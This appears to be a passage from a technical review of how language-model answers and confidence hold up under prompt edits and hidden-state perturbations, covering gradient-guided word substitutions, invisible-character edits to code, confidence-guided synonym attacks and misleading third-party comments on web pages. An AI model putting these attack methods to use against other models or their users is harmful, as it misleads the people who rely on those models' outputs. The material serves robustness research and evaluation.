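| Option labelled A | Margin, original wording | Margin, reworded |
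|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Second option | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Third option | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Fourth option | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.7 |

If the tester used only the original order, they would report a mean margin of 0.2 over the two wordings and a worst margin of −0.2. With all four rotations, the mean is −0.3 and the worst margin is −1.2.

Averaging over rotations removes the bias completely if each letter adds a fixed amount, because every option receives every letter once. Real biases may depend on the question, so some of the bias can remain. Rotations also keep the options in the same cyclic order. Four options have 24 possible orders, and testing all of them on a sample of questions would show whether the four rotations are enough. Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C" have to stay in place or be rewritten.

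Rotation can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for whichever option comes first. A tester can separate them by keeping the options in the same order and changing their labels, for example to D, C, B and A. Romanou and colleagues list Zheng et al. (2023) and Alzahrani et al. (2024) as earlier studies that distinguish these two biases.

### Scoring whole answers

Some tests score the text of each answer instead of a letter. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Every token adds a negative number or zero, so long answers tend to score lower. Suppose a wrong answer has two tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the correct answer has six tokens with an average of −0.5. The totals are −2.0 and −3.0, so the wrong answer leads by 1.0. If the tester divides each total by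 the number of tokens, the correct answer leads by 0.5.

Dividing by length can favour long answers too much. In "the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland", the later words are almost certain given the earlier ones, so they raise the average without adding evidence that the answer is right. A third method subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. This method can overrate unusual answers, which have a very low probability after the neutral prompt.

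If the three methods rank different answers first, the margin depends on the scoring convention as well as the model. Rewording an answer can also change its length, so the cleanest test is to edit only the question. Comparing single letters avoids the length problem but brings back letter bias.

### Word substitutions guided by gradients

Fixed rewordings are the equivalent of the mild image changes discussed earlier. To search for a bad edit instead, a tester with access to the weights can use gradients. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before doing anything else. HotFlip, published by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues in 2018, uses the gradient with respect to an embedding to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. If $m$ is the correct-answer margin and the token at position *i* changes from *a* to *b*, the estimate is

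$$m_{\text{new}} - m \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} m$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. This is the first-order estimate from the section on gradients, applied to the difference between two words.

For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, a single gradient computation is enough to estimate the margin after each of about five million possible substitutions. The tester discards any that are not on an approved list of synonyms, runs those with the lowest estimated margins through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest actual margin. Further substitutions need a new gradient, because the effect of one word depends on the others.

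The gradient-based estimate is often poor because the replacement word's embedding is far from the original's. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and its gradient has a length of 8. If the embedding could move freely, a step of 0.6/8 = 0.075 in the steepest downward direction would produce a tie. But the nearest synonym might be 1.0 away, in a direction whose cosine with the steepest downward direction is only 0.05. The estimated drop is then 8 × 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.4, which is too small to change the predicted class. The substitution also moves the embedding about 13 times as far as the ideal step, so curvature can cause a much larger error in the estimate.

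Taking the ideal step and then rounding to the nearest token doesn't solve this problem. After a step of 0.075, the nearest token is still the original word, so the prompt doesn't change. A longer step may land near an unrelated word. Formento and colleagues note that projecting from embeddings back to tokens tends to produce unnatural text that loses the original meaning. So a short distance to the decision boundary in embedding space shows that the network is sensitive to changes in its input vectors, but there may be no sentence that exploits this sensitivity.

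### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

For a language model, "confidence" can refer to at least three different measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's token or tokens | Requires an interface that returns probabilities |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears | Slow and imprecise |
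| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write how likely its answer is to be right | The written number may not follow the other two measurements |

If the model answers with a single letter and samples directly from its probabilities, agreement estimates the renormalised token probability. With 100 samples, a true probability of 0.57 could easily give an estimate between 0.47 and 0.67, so the fall in top confidence to 0.49 would be hard to detect. If the model always picks its most likely token, agreement will be close to 100% whatever the probability was.

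Agreement between runs and the token probability of the answer can differ when the model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning may settle the answer before the model gives it, so the chosen letter's probability can be close to 1. Another run may reach a different letter with a similarly high probability. Agreement measures this variation, which doesn't show up in the token probability from a single run. Measuring the letter's probability before any reasoning tests the model in a different mode from the one people use.

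Stated confidence is text that the model generates, so it also depends on how the tester asks. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 and describes a search for suitable example scores to put in the prompt. A report on stated confidence should therefore include the full prompt. (Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to predict whether its answer is right, an approach related to the next section.)

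*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of estimating confidence, including token probabilities and stated confidence, on 11 language models. It measures robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across equivalent prompts. Most of the methods were robust by this measure. However, the calculation includes only prompts that lead to an equivalent answer. It would leave out the worked example above, where the rewording changes the answer, so it can't show whether confidence gives any warning of such a change.

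Most of the methods did badly on another of their tests, which checks whether confidence changes when the model gives an answer with a different meaning. Ordinary metrics can miss this failure. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues scored each answer only by the difficulty of its question. The score had a calibration error of only 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 because it distinguished easy questions from hard ones, but it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

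### Who can see token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit. Closed models vary in how much access they give. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, obtained token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, so Formento and colleagues' later description of commercial interfaces as returning only the generated text is too general.

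In 2026, several companies offered decision models, which choose from a supplied list of actions and return a probability for each one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested such models from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI and Microsoft. A tester can calculate a margin from the action probabilities, but these aren't necessarily raw token probabilities. TypeSafe AI, for example, trains its Jev models to return probabilities that match observed outcomes.

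Access to token probabilities can differ between models from the same provider and can change, so the tester should check the documentation for the exact version. An interface may list only the few most likely tokens. If the correct letter is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the last token shown, so the tester can report only an upper limit on the margin.

### How word edits affect stated confidence

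When token probabilities are unavailable, the easiest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how easily edits to a prompt can lower this stated confidence. They used 200 questions from each of three collections: medical exam questions, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning). The models gave an answer and a confidence percentage in four ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, with a separate confidence for each step, or as an average over several sampled responses.

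Two of the attacks rank words by how much the stated confidence changes when each word is removed, then edit the most important ones. One substitutes synonyms, and the other also introduces typos. The other two attacks repeatedly make random edits to try to lower the confidence. One uses only typos, while the other replaces words, removes them or swaps adjacent ones. The table gives average results for several combinations, with drops in percentage points over all questions.

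| Model | Edits | Drop in stated confidence | Questions with any drop | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Targeted synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word edits | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Targeted synonyms and typos | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word edits | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
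| GPT-4o | Targeted synonyms and typos | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | Random word edits | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The answers changed much more than the confidence did. Random word edits changed 42% of the smaller models' correct answers but lowered average stated confidence by less than 8 points. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since removing a word can remove information needed to answer the question. On yes/no questions, changing a wrong answer normally corrects it, so the last column doesn't measure harm.

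Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. At least one of these results comes from very few questions. For Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA, the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of the correct answers. These are all multiples of one-seventh, and the corresponding percentages for wrong answers are consistent with a total of 193. The model therefore seems to have answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly. That is so far below what guessing would achieve that the scoring for this combination may be faulty.

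Another test in the same paper removed words from the question one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, as they should. Average stated confidence fluctuated without a clear pattern and stayed within 15 points of its original value, even when most of the question was gone. This stability is undesirable, like that of the undertrained image network whose confidence hardly responded to anything. A small drop in stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is secure.

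Asking a model to state its confidence can change its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models kept their answers while someone argued against them over several turns. When the models also had to state their confidence, they changed their answers more often on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The study used persuasive arguments rather than rewordings, but a tester can check for a similar effect by running part of the test without the confidence question.

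### Stated confidence as a guide for attacks

Changes in a model's stated confidence can help an attacker, even though stated confidence is a poor warning for users. Formento and colleagues asked a model for up to 20 guesses about the same text, then for its confidence in each guess on a five-level scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". They numbered the levels 1 to 5 and combined them with the guesses into one score per class. Their search selects up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a substitution if it lowers the score of the correct class.

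They compared this with attacks that see only the predicted label. Success means changing an answer that was originally correct.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
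| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

The new attack did better in all six comparisons, which suggests that the score contains some information about how close the model is to changing its answer. Combining several guesses probably helps, because it gives the search a finer signal than one stated percentage. The improvement was sometimes small, and the problem of invalid substitutions applies to all these success rates.

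The attack worked best on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that both models answered correctly only 60% of the time. Many of their answers were probably close to guesses. Formento and colleagues call Llama-3-8B well calibrated on this task, with a calibration error of 0.049. But its AUROC for separating the classes was only 0.661, compared with 0.970 on film reviews, where the calibration error was larger (0.126). A model can have a low calibration error by assigning modest confidence to answers that are often wrong.

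### Invisible changes to program code

Some edits change the stored text but not what a person sees on the screen. Wen and colleagues made such edits to short programs using special characters. They showed a model a program and a description, asked whether the two matched, and restricted the reply to "Yes" or "No". The test used 300 problems, and each change affected between 20% and 100% of the eligible characters.

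All three models answered every unaltered case correctly. When the changes inserted characters that the display hides as deleted, an early version of GPT-3.5 was correct 60.3% of the time at the 20% level and 15.3% at the 100% level. With look-alike characters, it was still correct 67.7% of the time at the 100% level. GPT-4o was correct only 0% to 2.3% of the time across all the alterations.

These figures are hard to interpret because "Yes" was always the correct answer. A model that always output "Yes" would have scored 100%, and one that output "No" whenever a program contained strange characters would have scored 0% on the altered programs. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has a built-in guardrail against such characters, but the test can't distinguish a guardrail from a failure to understand the code. Including descriptions that don't match their programs would have helped.

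The reported confidence is also an adjusted score, not a probability. A correct reply scores its token probability minus the average for unaltered code (the clean average), and a wrong reply scores −100, whatever its probability. The reported confidence is the average of these scores plus the clean average. For GPT-4o, whose clean average is about 81%, it is −19% when every reply is wrong.

For the early GPT-3.5, the same formula gives a confidence of 95.5% on clean inputs and 41.8% at the 20% level. This implies that its correct replies at that level had an average probability of about 72%, so more than half of the apparent loss of confidence comes from the penalty for wrong replies. Reporting the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" for each program would have kept confidence separate from accuracy and shown how close each reply was to changing.

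### Results from 2026

Romanou and colleagues applied their checked edits to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured accuracy, not confidence. For each group of edits, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy from any one edit, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

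| Model | Typos and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much less sensitive to padding than the small Llama model, but not clearly less sensitive to typos. GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning. Choosing the worst edit in each group slightly inflates the drops, because chance makes some edits look worse than they are.

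The paper also splits the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four versions of the prompt and another under two of the four. Of the total variance of 0.1875, the questions account for 0.0625 and the prompts for 0.125, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or 0.67.

Because this score is a fraction, it can be high for a model that rarely fails. If a model always answers 99 questions correctly and answers one more correctly half the time, its brittleness is about 0.50, although no prompt can change its accuracy by more than one percentage point. The mean and worst margins avoid this problem and also capture changes too small to flip an answer.

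Li and colleagues directly measured the confidence of current products. They gave four decision models 1,440 simple calculation tasks on simulated web pages, with and without a third-party comment containing either a false result or a false reading of the data. The comment changed the meaning of the input by adding a claim, but the task, the original data and the correct action stayed the same.

On clean pages, the models were right 91.0% of the time, with an average calibration error of 2.6%. False results raised that error to 36.7%, and false readings of the data raised it to 36.1%. The effect varied widely, and for Jev 1.14 the error was 6.9% with false results but 52.8% with false readings. For Jev 1.13, false results reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, while average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. On 46% of the tasks it had originally got right, it now gave a wrong answer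 with a confidence of at least 0.8, so a filter at that level would have accepted those answers.

A short period of reasoning seemed to help. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base model, on 48 of the tasks. When both were told to treat outside claims cautiously, accuracy on the misleading pages was 38.5% for the decision model and 95.8% for the chat model with about 30 tokens of reasoning. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

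Reasoning explains only part of the difference. With the ordinary instructions, the misleading comments succeeded 61.5% of the time against the decision model, 35.4% against the chat model without reasoning, and 16.7% against the chat model with a little reasoning. More than half of the drop came with the change of interface, without any reasoning.

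## Language models: perturbing the final hidden state

An edit to a prompt has to change whole tokens, but a tester with access to a model's weights can change its internal vectors by any amount. The final hidden state is the easiest of these vectors to study. The output layer computes the next-token logits from it, and that computation is linear, so the distance to a different answer has an exact formula. It is less clear whether that distance predicts how the model will respond to an actual prompt edit.

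### The distance to a tie

The output layer stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state *h*. If the model predicts token *a*, its lead over a rival *b* is

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two output vectors. The lead shrinks fastest when *h* moves in the direction of $w_b - w_a$, and each unit of movement then reduces it by $\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert_2$. The two tokens therefore tie at a distance of

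$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert_2}$$

This is the same ratio as the gradient estimate for images, but here it is exact because the slope is the same everywhere.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A, and its two rivals are B and C:

| Rival | Logits behind A | Distance between output vectors | Distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
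| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A has the highest logit and B the second highest, but switching the prediction from A to C takes a much smaller change to the hidden state than switching it to B. The output vectors of A and B are so similar that most changes to the hidden state raise or lower both logits together, which makes it hard to raise B's logit above A's.

The tester can compute the distance to every token in the vocabulary without running the model again. For a multiple-choice question, the tester should compare only the answer letters, because otherwise the nearest token may be the model's chosen letter with a space before it.

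If every question has the same two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", the denominator is constant, so the tie distance ranks questions in the same order as the logit margin. With four answer letters, the denominator takes one of six fixed values, one for each pair of letters, so the rankings can differ. The tie distance can add more information beyond the margin when the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

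### Normalisation layers

Many language models rescale the hidden state just before the output layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector *u* by its root mean square *s* and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The formula above applies to the rescaled vector.

A tester who changes *u* instead will get different distances. Doubling *u*, for instance, leaves every logit as it was. The tie is still a flat surface, because dividing two logits by the same positive number can't change which is larger. With γ for the learned weights and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the distance before normalisation is

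$$\frac{s\,(z_a - z_b)}{\lVert \gamma \odot (w_a - w_b) \rVert_2}$$

If *s* is 10 and all the weights are 1, the tie with C moves from 1.5 to 15. A report should therefore state where the tester made the change. Dividing the distance by the length of the hidden state makes models easier to compare. If that length is 60, a tie at 1.5 corresponds to a rotation of about 1.4 degrees.

The formula also gives a robustness certificate, which guarantees that in this example no change to the normalised hidden state shorter than 1.5 can put another letter ahead of A. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the prompt, and replacing one word with a synonym may move the hidden state by much more than 1.5.

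### CCPS

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, used changes to the final hidden state to estimate whether an answer is right. Their method, CCPS, works as follows for each token in the answer:

1. Record the hidden state *h* from which the model produced the token.
2. Compute the gradient of the token's loss, −log *p*, with respect to *h*, and divide it by its length to get a direction *d*.
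3. Move the hidden state to *h* + 4*d*, *h* + 8*d* and so on up to *h* + 20*d*, and compute the logits at each of the five points.
4. Summarise the original and perturbed outputs in 75 numbers.

A small trained network then converts these numbers into a probability that the whole answer is correct.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the maximum of 20 because every model they tested began to produce gibberish at about that distance. These perturbations are therefore not small. In the example above, even the step of 4 is well past the tie with C.

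The search follows the gradient of the loss for token *a*, which is $\mu - w_a$, where μ is the average of the output vectors weighted by their tokens' probabilities. It therefore moves away from the chosen token's vector towards the average, rather than straight towards the nearest rival. If B and C are the only rivals, and their vectors lie at right angles as seen from A's, the search reaches the tie with C at 1.8 instead of 1.5. The size of the perturbation needed to change the answer in this direction is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that would change it.

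Twelve of the 75 numbers describe the original output, including the token's probability, the margin and the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are). Another three are the length of the gradient, the perturbation needed to change the top token, and a summary of how much the perturbations affect the token's log-probability. The remaining 60 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, over the five steps, of 15 measurements such as the margin after perturbation.

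Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the classifier on questions from 16 public collections, labelled by whether the language model had answered correctly. They left the language model unchanged. The classifier for multiple-choice questions has only 9,542 trainable parameters, and a version for open-ended answers of up to 30 tokens has about 22,000.

The CCPS experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from the harder MMLU-Pro. The experiments compared CCPS with seven other methods, some in several versions. The two strongest of the seven were Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the language model to judge its own answers, and LitCab, which trains an extra layer to adjust the logits.

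Compared with the better of these two, CCPS reduced the ECE by about 55% on average and raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by about 6 points. Averaging their results separately for each test gives a more varied picture:

| Test | Average fall in ECE | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 50% | 9.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 79% | 8.7 points |
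| MMLU, open-ended | 34% | 0.8 points |

On open-ended questions, Calibration-Tuning ranked the answers of the two smaller models better than CCPS did. CCPS's large gains elsewhere are partly due to weak baselines. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, Calibration-Tuning ranked multiple-choice answers about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.516 on MMLU and 0.499 on MMLU-Pro.

One of the comparisons also contains an error. The ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. For LitCab on Qwen2.5-32B and multiple-choice MMLU, the reported Brier score is 0.159, so the ECE can be at most 0.40, but the reported ECE is 0.432. Leaving out this comparison lowers the average improvement only from 55% to 52%.

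Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report a 5-point gain in accuracy. This must refer to the classifier's judgments of which answers are correct, because CCPS doesn't change the answers.

CCPS is much faster than measuring agreement across many sampled answers because it only reruns the model's output layer. For each token, it computes one gradient and runs that layer five extra times. In a separate comparison, CCPS had a lower calibration error than agreement across samples for every model and test.

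### How much the perturbation contributes

A classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers might do well without any perturbation. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the 12 clean features alone and on the 63 perturbation features alone. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, the results were:

| Features | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 clean features | 21.0% | 0.590 |
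| 63 perturbation features | 11.0% | 0.707 |
| All 75 | 4.2% | 0.740 |

Supervised training on the clean features was not enough, since LitCab reached an AUROC of only 0.680 on the same test. The perturbation features did much better, and adding the clean features reduced the calibration error further. For Llama-3.1-8B, the perturbation features beat the clean ones by 6.7 AUROC points on multiple-choice MMLU and by 12.7 points on the open-ended version.

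However, these perturbations reveal nothing new about the network. The direction *d* depends only on the clean probabilities and the fixed output vectors, so anyone with those vectors and all the clean logits could calculate the perturbed logits without running the model. By Kalita and Singh's argument about image classifiers, the perturbed logits therefore add no information for a classifier that already has all the clean ones.

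The perturbation features probably help because they summarise the logits and the distances between output vectors in a form a small classifier can use. The 12 clean features are a much cruder summary, so the ablation changes how detailed the summary is as well as whether the hidden state is perturbed. A fairer control would use 63 numbers calculated without moving the hidden state, such as the highest logits and the shortest tie distances. Another would keep the five steps but replace the gradient direction with a random one.

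Some evidence suggests that the summary itself is useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that CCPS outperformed SAPLMA, a method that trains a classifier directly on a model's hidden states. One version of SAPLMA was trained on the final hidden state, which contains everything needed to calculate the logits, but its classifier had to learn the useful patterns from that state.

They also examined which features most affected the trained classifier. The entropy of the original output was consistently important. The classifier estimated a higher probability that the answer was correct when changing the token required a larger perturbation, and when the margin after perturbation was larger.

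### The Token Constraint Bound

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a stability score that needs no training or labelled answers. It measures how quickly the next-token probabilities change as the hidden state *h* changes. For a small change Δ*h*, the probabilities change by approximately *J*Δ*h*, where the Jacobian *J* contains the derivative of each probability with respect to each entry of *h*. The row of *J* for token *i* is $p_i(w_i - \mu)$, where μ is again the average output vector.

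The Frobenius norm of *J*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, limits how much the matrix can stretch a change. If the tester accepts a change of L2 length up to ε in the probabilities, the largest acceptable change to the hidden state is approximately

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert J \rVert_F} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu \rVert_2^2}}$$

Liu and colleagues call this the Token Constraint Bound. They set ε to 1.0 in every experiment, which is a very large tolerance because two probability distributions can't be more than √2 apart. They use the bound mainly to compare prompts, and its values shouldn't be read as safe distances.

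A two-token example shows why. If the output vectors are 2.0 apart and the top token has probability *p*, the tie distance is log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/2 and the bound is 1/(2√2 *p*(1 − *p*)).

| Top probability | Distance to a tie | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 35.7 |
| 0.9999 | 4.6 | 3,536 |

At a probability of 0.50, the slightest change can alter the answer, but the bound is still 1.4. At 0.9999, the bound is more than 700 times the distance to a tie. This is the saturation problem described in the section on gradients.

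The formula captures how close the rival tokens' output vectors are to the top token's, which the probabilities alone don't. Liu and colleagues kept the probabilities fixed and moved the output vectors of the ten strongest rivals either halfway towards the top token's vector or the same distance away from it. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away.

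### Indecision can look like stability

The bound is also high when the model has no preference at all. Suppose *K* tokens each have a probability of 1/*K*, and their output vectors all lie at a distance *R* from the average. The sum in the formula is then *K* × (1/*K*²) × *R*², or *R*²/*K*, so with ε = 1

$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{K}}{R}$$

A model that is undecided among 100 tokens scores five times as high as one that is undecided among four, although the distance to a tie is zero in both cases. Each of the 100 probabilities is tiny, so a small movement of the hidden state cannot change any of them much in absolute terms, but even the smallest movement can change the top token.

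Liu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They define the effective vocabulary size as 1/Σ*p*², which equals *K* when *K* tokens are equally likely. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size and at −0.40 with the logit margin. Prompts with less certain predictions therefore tended to score as more stable.

On 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the effective vocabulary size fell to 0.08 and the correlation with the margin rose to 0.62. The bound is easier to interpret in this range, but a tester who already has the margin may not learn much more from the bound.

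Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good prompt produces a high bound. They placed 16 different phrases before the same continuation and found that the bound rose almost linearly with the difference in meaning between each phrase and a reference phrase (*R*² = 0.91). Less related phrases therefore scored as more stable, perhaps because the model's next-token predictions were less confident.

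The bound can also be high when the model is confidently wrong. In one arithmetic problem, a man earned $60 trimming branches at $0.25 each, and Llama-3.1-8B had to work out how many he trimmed on each of 12 trees. It originally gave the correct answer, 20, with a bound of 8.20. When Liu and colleagues added the irrelevant fact that he works seven days a week, the model answered incorrectly and the bound rose to 46.97. When the prompt included that fact and an instruction to use algebra, but no worked examples, the answer was still wrong and the bound reached 49,450.

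The bound grew about 6,000 times because of saturation. The logit margin rose from 3.25 to 11.29, so the tie distance grew only about 3.5 times if the output vectors of the top two tokens were equally far apart in both cases. For such problems, Liu and colleagues typically measured the bound after the reasoning, just before the model wrote its final number, so a high value may only mean that the model will copy out its own result.

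### Random noise and real prompt edits

Adding random noise to the hidden state is a poor substitute for editing the prompt, because it would make almost any answer look stable. As with images, the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In a hidden state with 4,096 values, random noise typically changes the lead by only 1/64 as much as a change of the same length in the worst direction. If a change of length 1.5 in the worst direction produces a tie, random noise would need a length of about 96 for its typical effect to be large enough to close the gap.

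Non-adversarial edits to real prompts do much more damage than this suggests. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) made random changes to the prompts for nine classification tasks. Some changes affected only the prompt's format, while others added typos, markup, invisible characters or look-alike characters to the text. Each task had 200 examples, and each example had 200 altered versions for each type of change.

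Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy. The table shows how much balanced accuracy the models lost relative to clean prompts, and the effect of a correction explained below.

| Model and changes | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered by correction | Effect of correction on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
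| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

These losses are larger than they would be on randomly selected tasks, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes reduced performance by more than 1%. The results also varied widely between tasks.

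Their explanation is that the effects of many edits don't average out to zero. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 2.0 on the clean prompt, and edits change the margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average margin stays at 2.0, a flip requires a drop of four standard deviations and almost never happens. If the edits lower the average margin to 0.5, about 16% of them will flip the answer. The clean margin is 2.0 in both cases, so measuring it can't show which case applies.

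Zero-mean noise in the final hidden state can't reproduce this shift. The output layer is linear, so if the changes to its input average to zero, the changes to the logits do too. The shift must come from how the edits affect the earlier, nonlinear layers.

The advantage of the worst direction over a typical one also depends on how many directions the hidden state can move in. Zhou and colleagues found that the features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. If edits moved the hidden state at random within five directions, one of which led straight to the tie, this advantage would be only about √5, or 2.2, instead of 64.

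To correct the shift, they fitted a linear regression that predicts it from the model's features, then subtracted the prediction from the logits. This requires clean prompts and edited copies of them, but not the correct answers. The correction recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in five of the six combinations in the table, but lost some accuracy on clean prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also derived a limit on how far edits can move a logit. Over *m* prompts, with an overall failure probability of at most φ, the movement of logit *i* stays below

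$$C_i + \sqrt{\frac{V_i\,m}{\phi}}$$

where $C_i$ is the largest average shift on any prompt and $V_i$ the largest variance. The correction mainly aims to reduce $C_i$. The second term is very cautious. With 70 prompts and a failure probability of 5%, it equals about 37 standard deviations.

They argue that lowering the model's Lipschitz constant is not a practical remedy when the average shift is large. This seems too strong as a mathematical claim, because the average shift can't exceed the Lipschitz constant times the average length of the perturbation. A small enough constant would therefore limit the shift, although achieving one in a large language model may well be impractical.

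### Predicting which answers survive an edit

If an edit changes the hidden state by Δ*h*, the rival *b* overtakes the original answer *a* exactly when

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot \Delta h > z_a - z_b$$

An edit can't flip the answer unless it moves the hidden state by more than the shortest tie distance, but even a long movement may leave the answer unchanged if it points elsewhere. In the multiple-choice example, C ties with A at a distance of 1.5. A movement of length 20 whose cosine with the direction to C is 0.05 moves the state only 1.0 in that direction, so A stays ahead of C. With a cosine of 0.10, it moves the state 2.0, and C overtakes A. The tie distance can be calculated from the clean hidden state, but how far and in which direction edits to that prompt will move the state cannot.

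Zhou and colleagues combine these two kinds of information in their certificates. They certify a prompt if its correct-answer margin exceeds the expected shift plus an allowance for variation, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. Before the correction, the less strict version of the test certified an average of 8% to 9% of prompts for format changes and 9% to 32% for text changes. Balanced accuracy was close to 100% on edited copies of the certified prompts and significantly lower on edited copies of the others.

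This is good evidence that margins can predict stability when the tester also knows how edits affect the margins. It also applies to the tie distance on two-answer tasks, where both measures rank prompts identically. It doesn't show how well the clean hidden state would predict stability without that knowledge.

Liu and colleagues rewrote prompts to improve both accuracy and the Token Constraint Bound, then tested them with paraphrases, reordered examples and similar changes. The worst accuracy under these changes was 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the correct answer more probable and 25% for the original prompts. But the rewriting included clearer instructions and better examples, which could have made the prompts more robust regardless of any change in the bound. The experiment also compares sets of prompts and doesn't test whether the bound identifies which answers will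 change.

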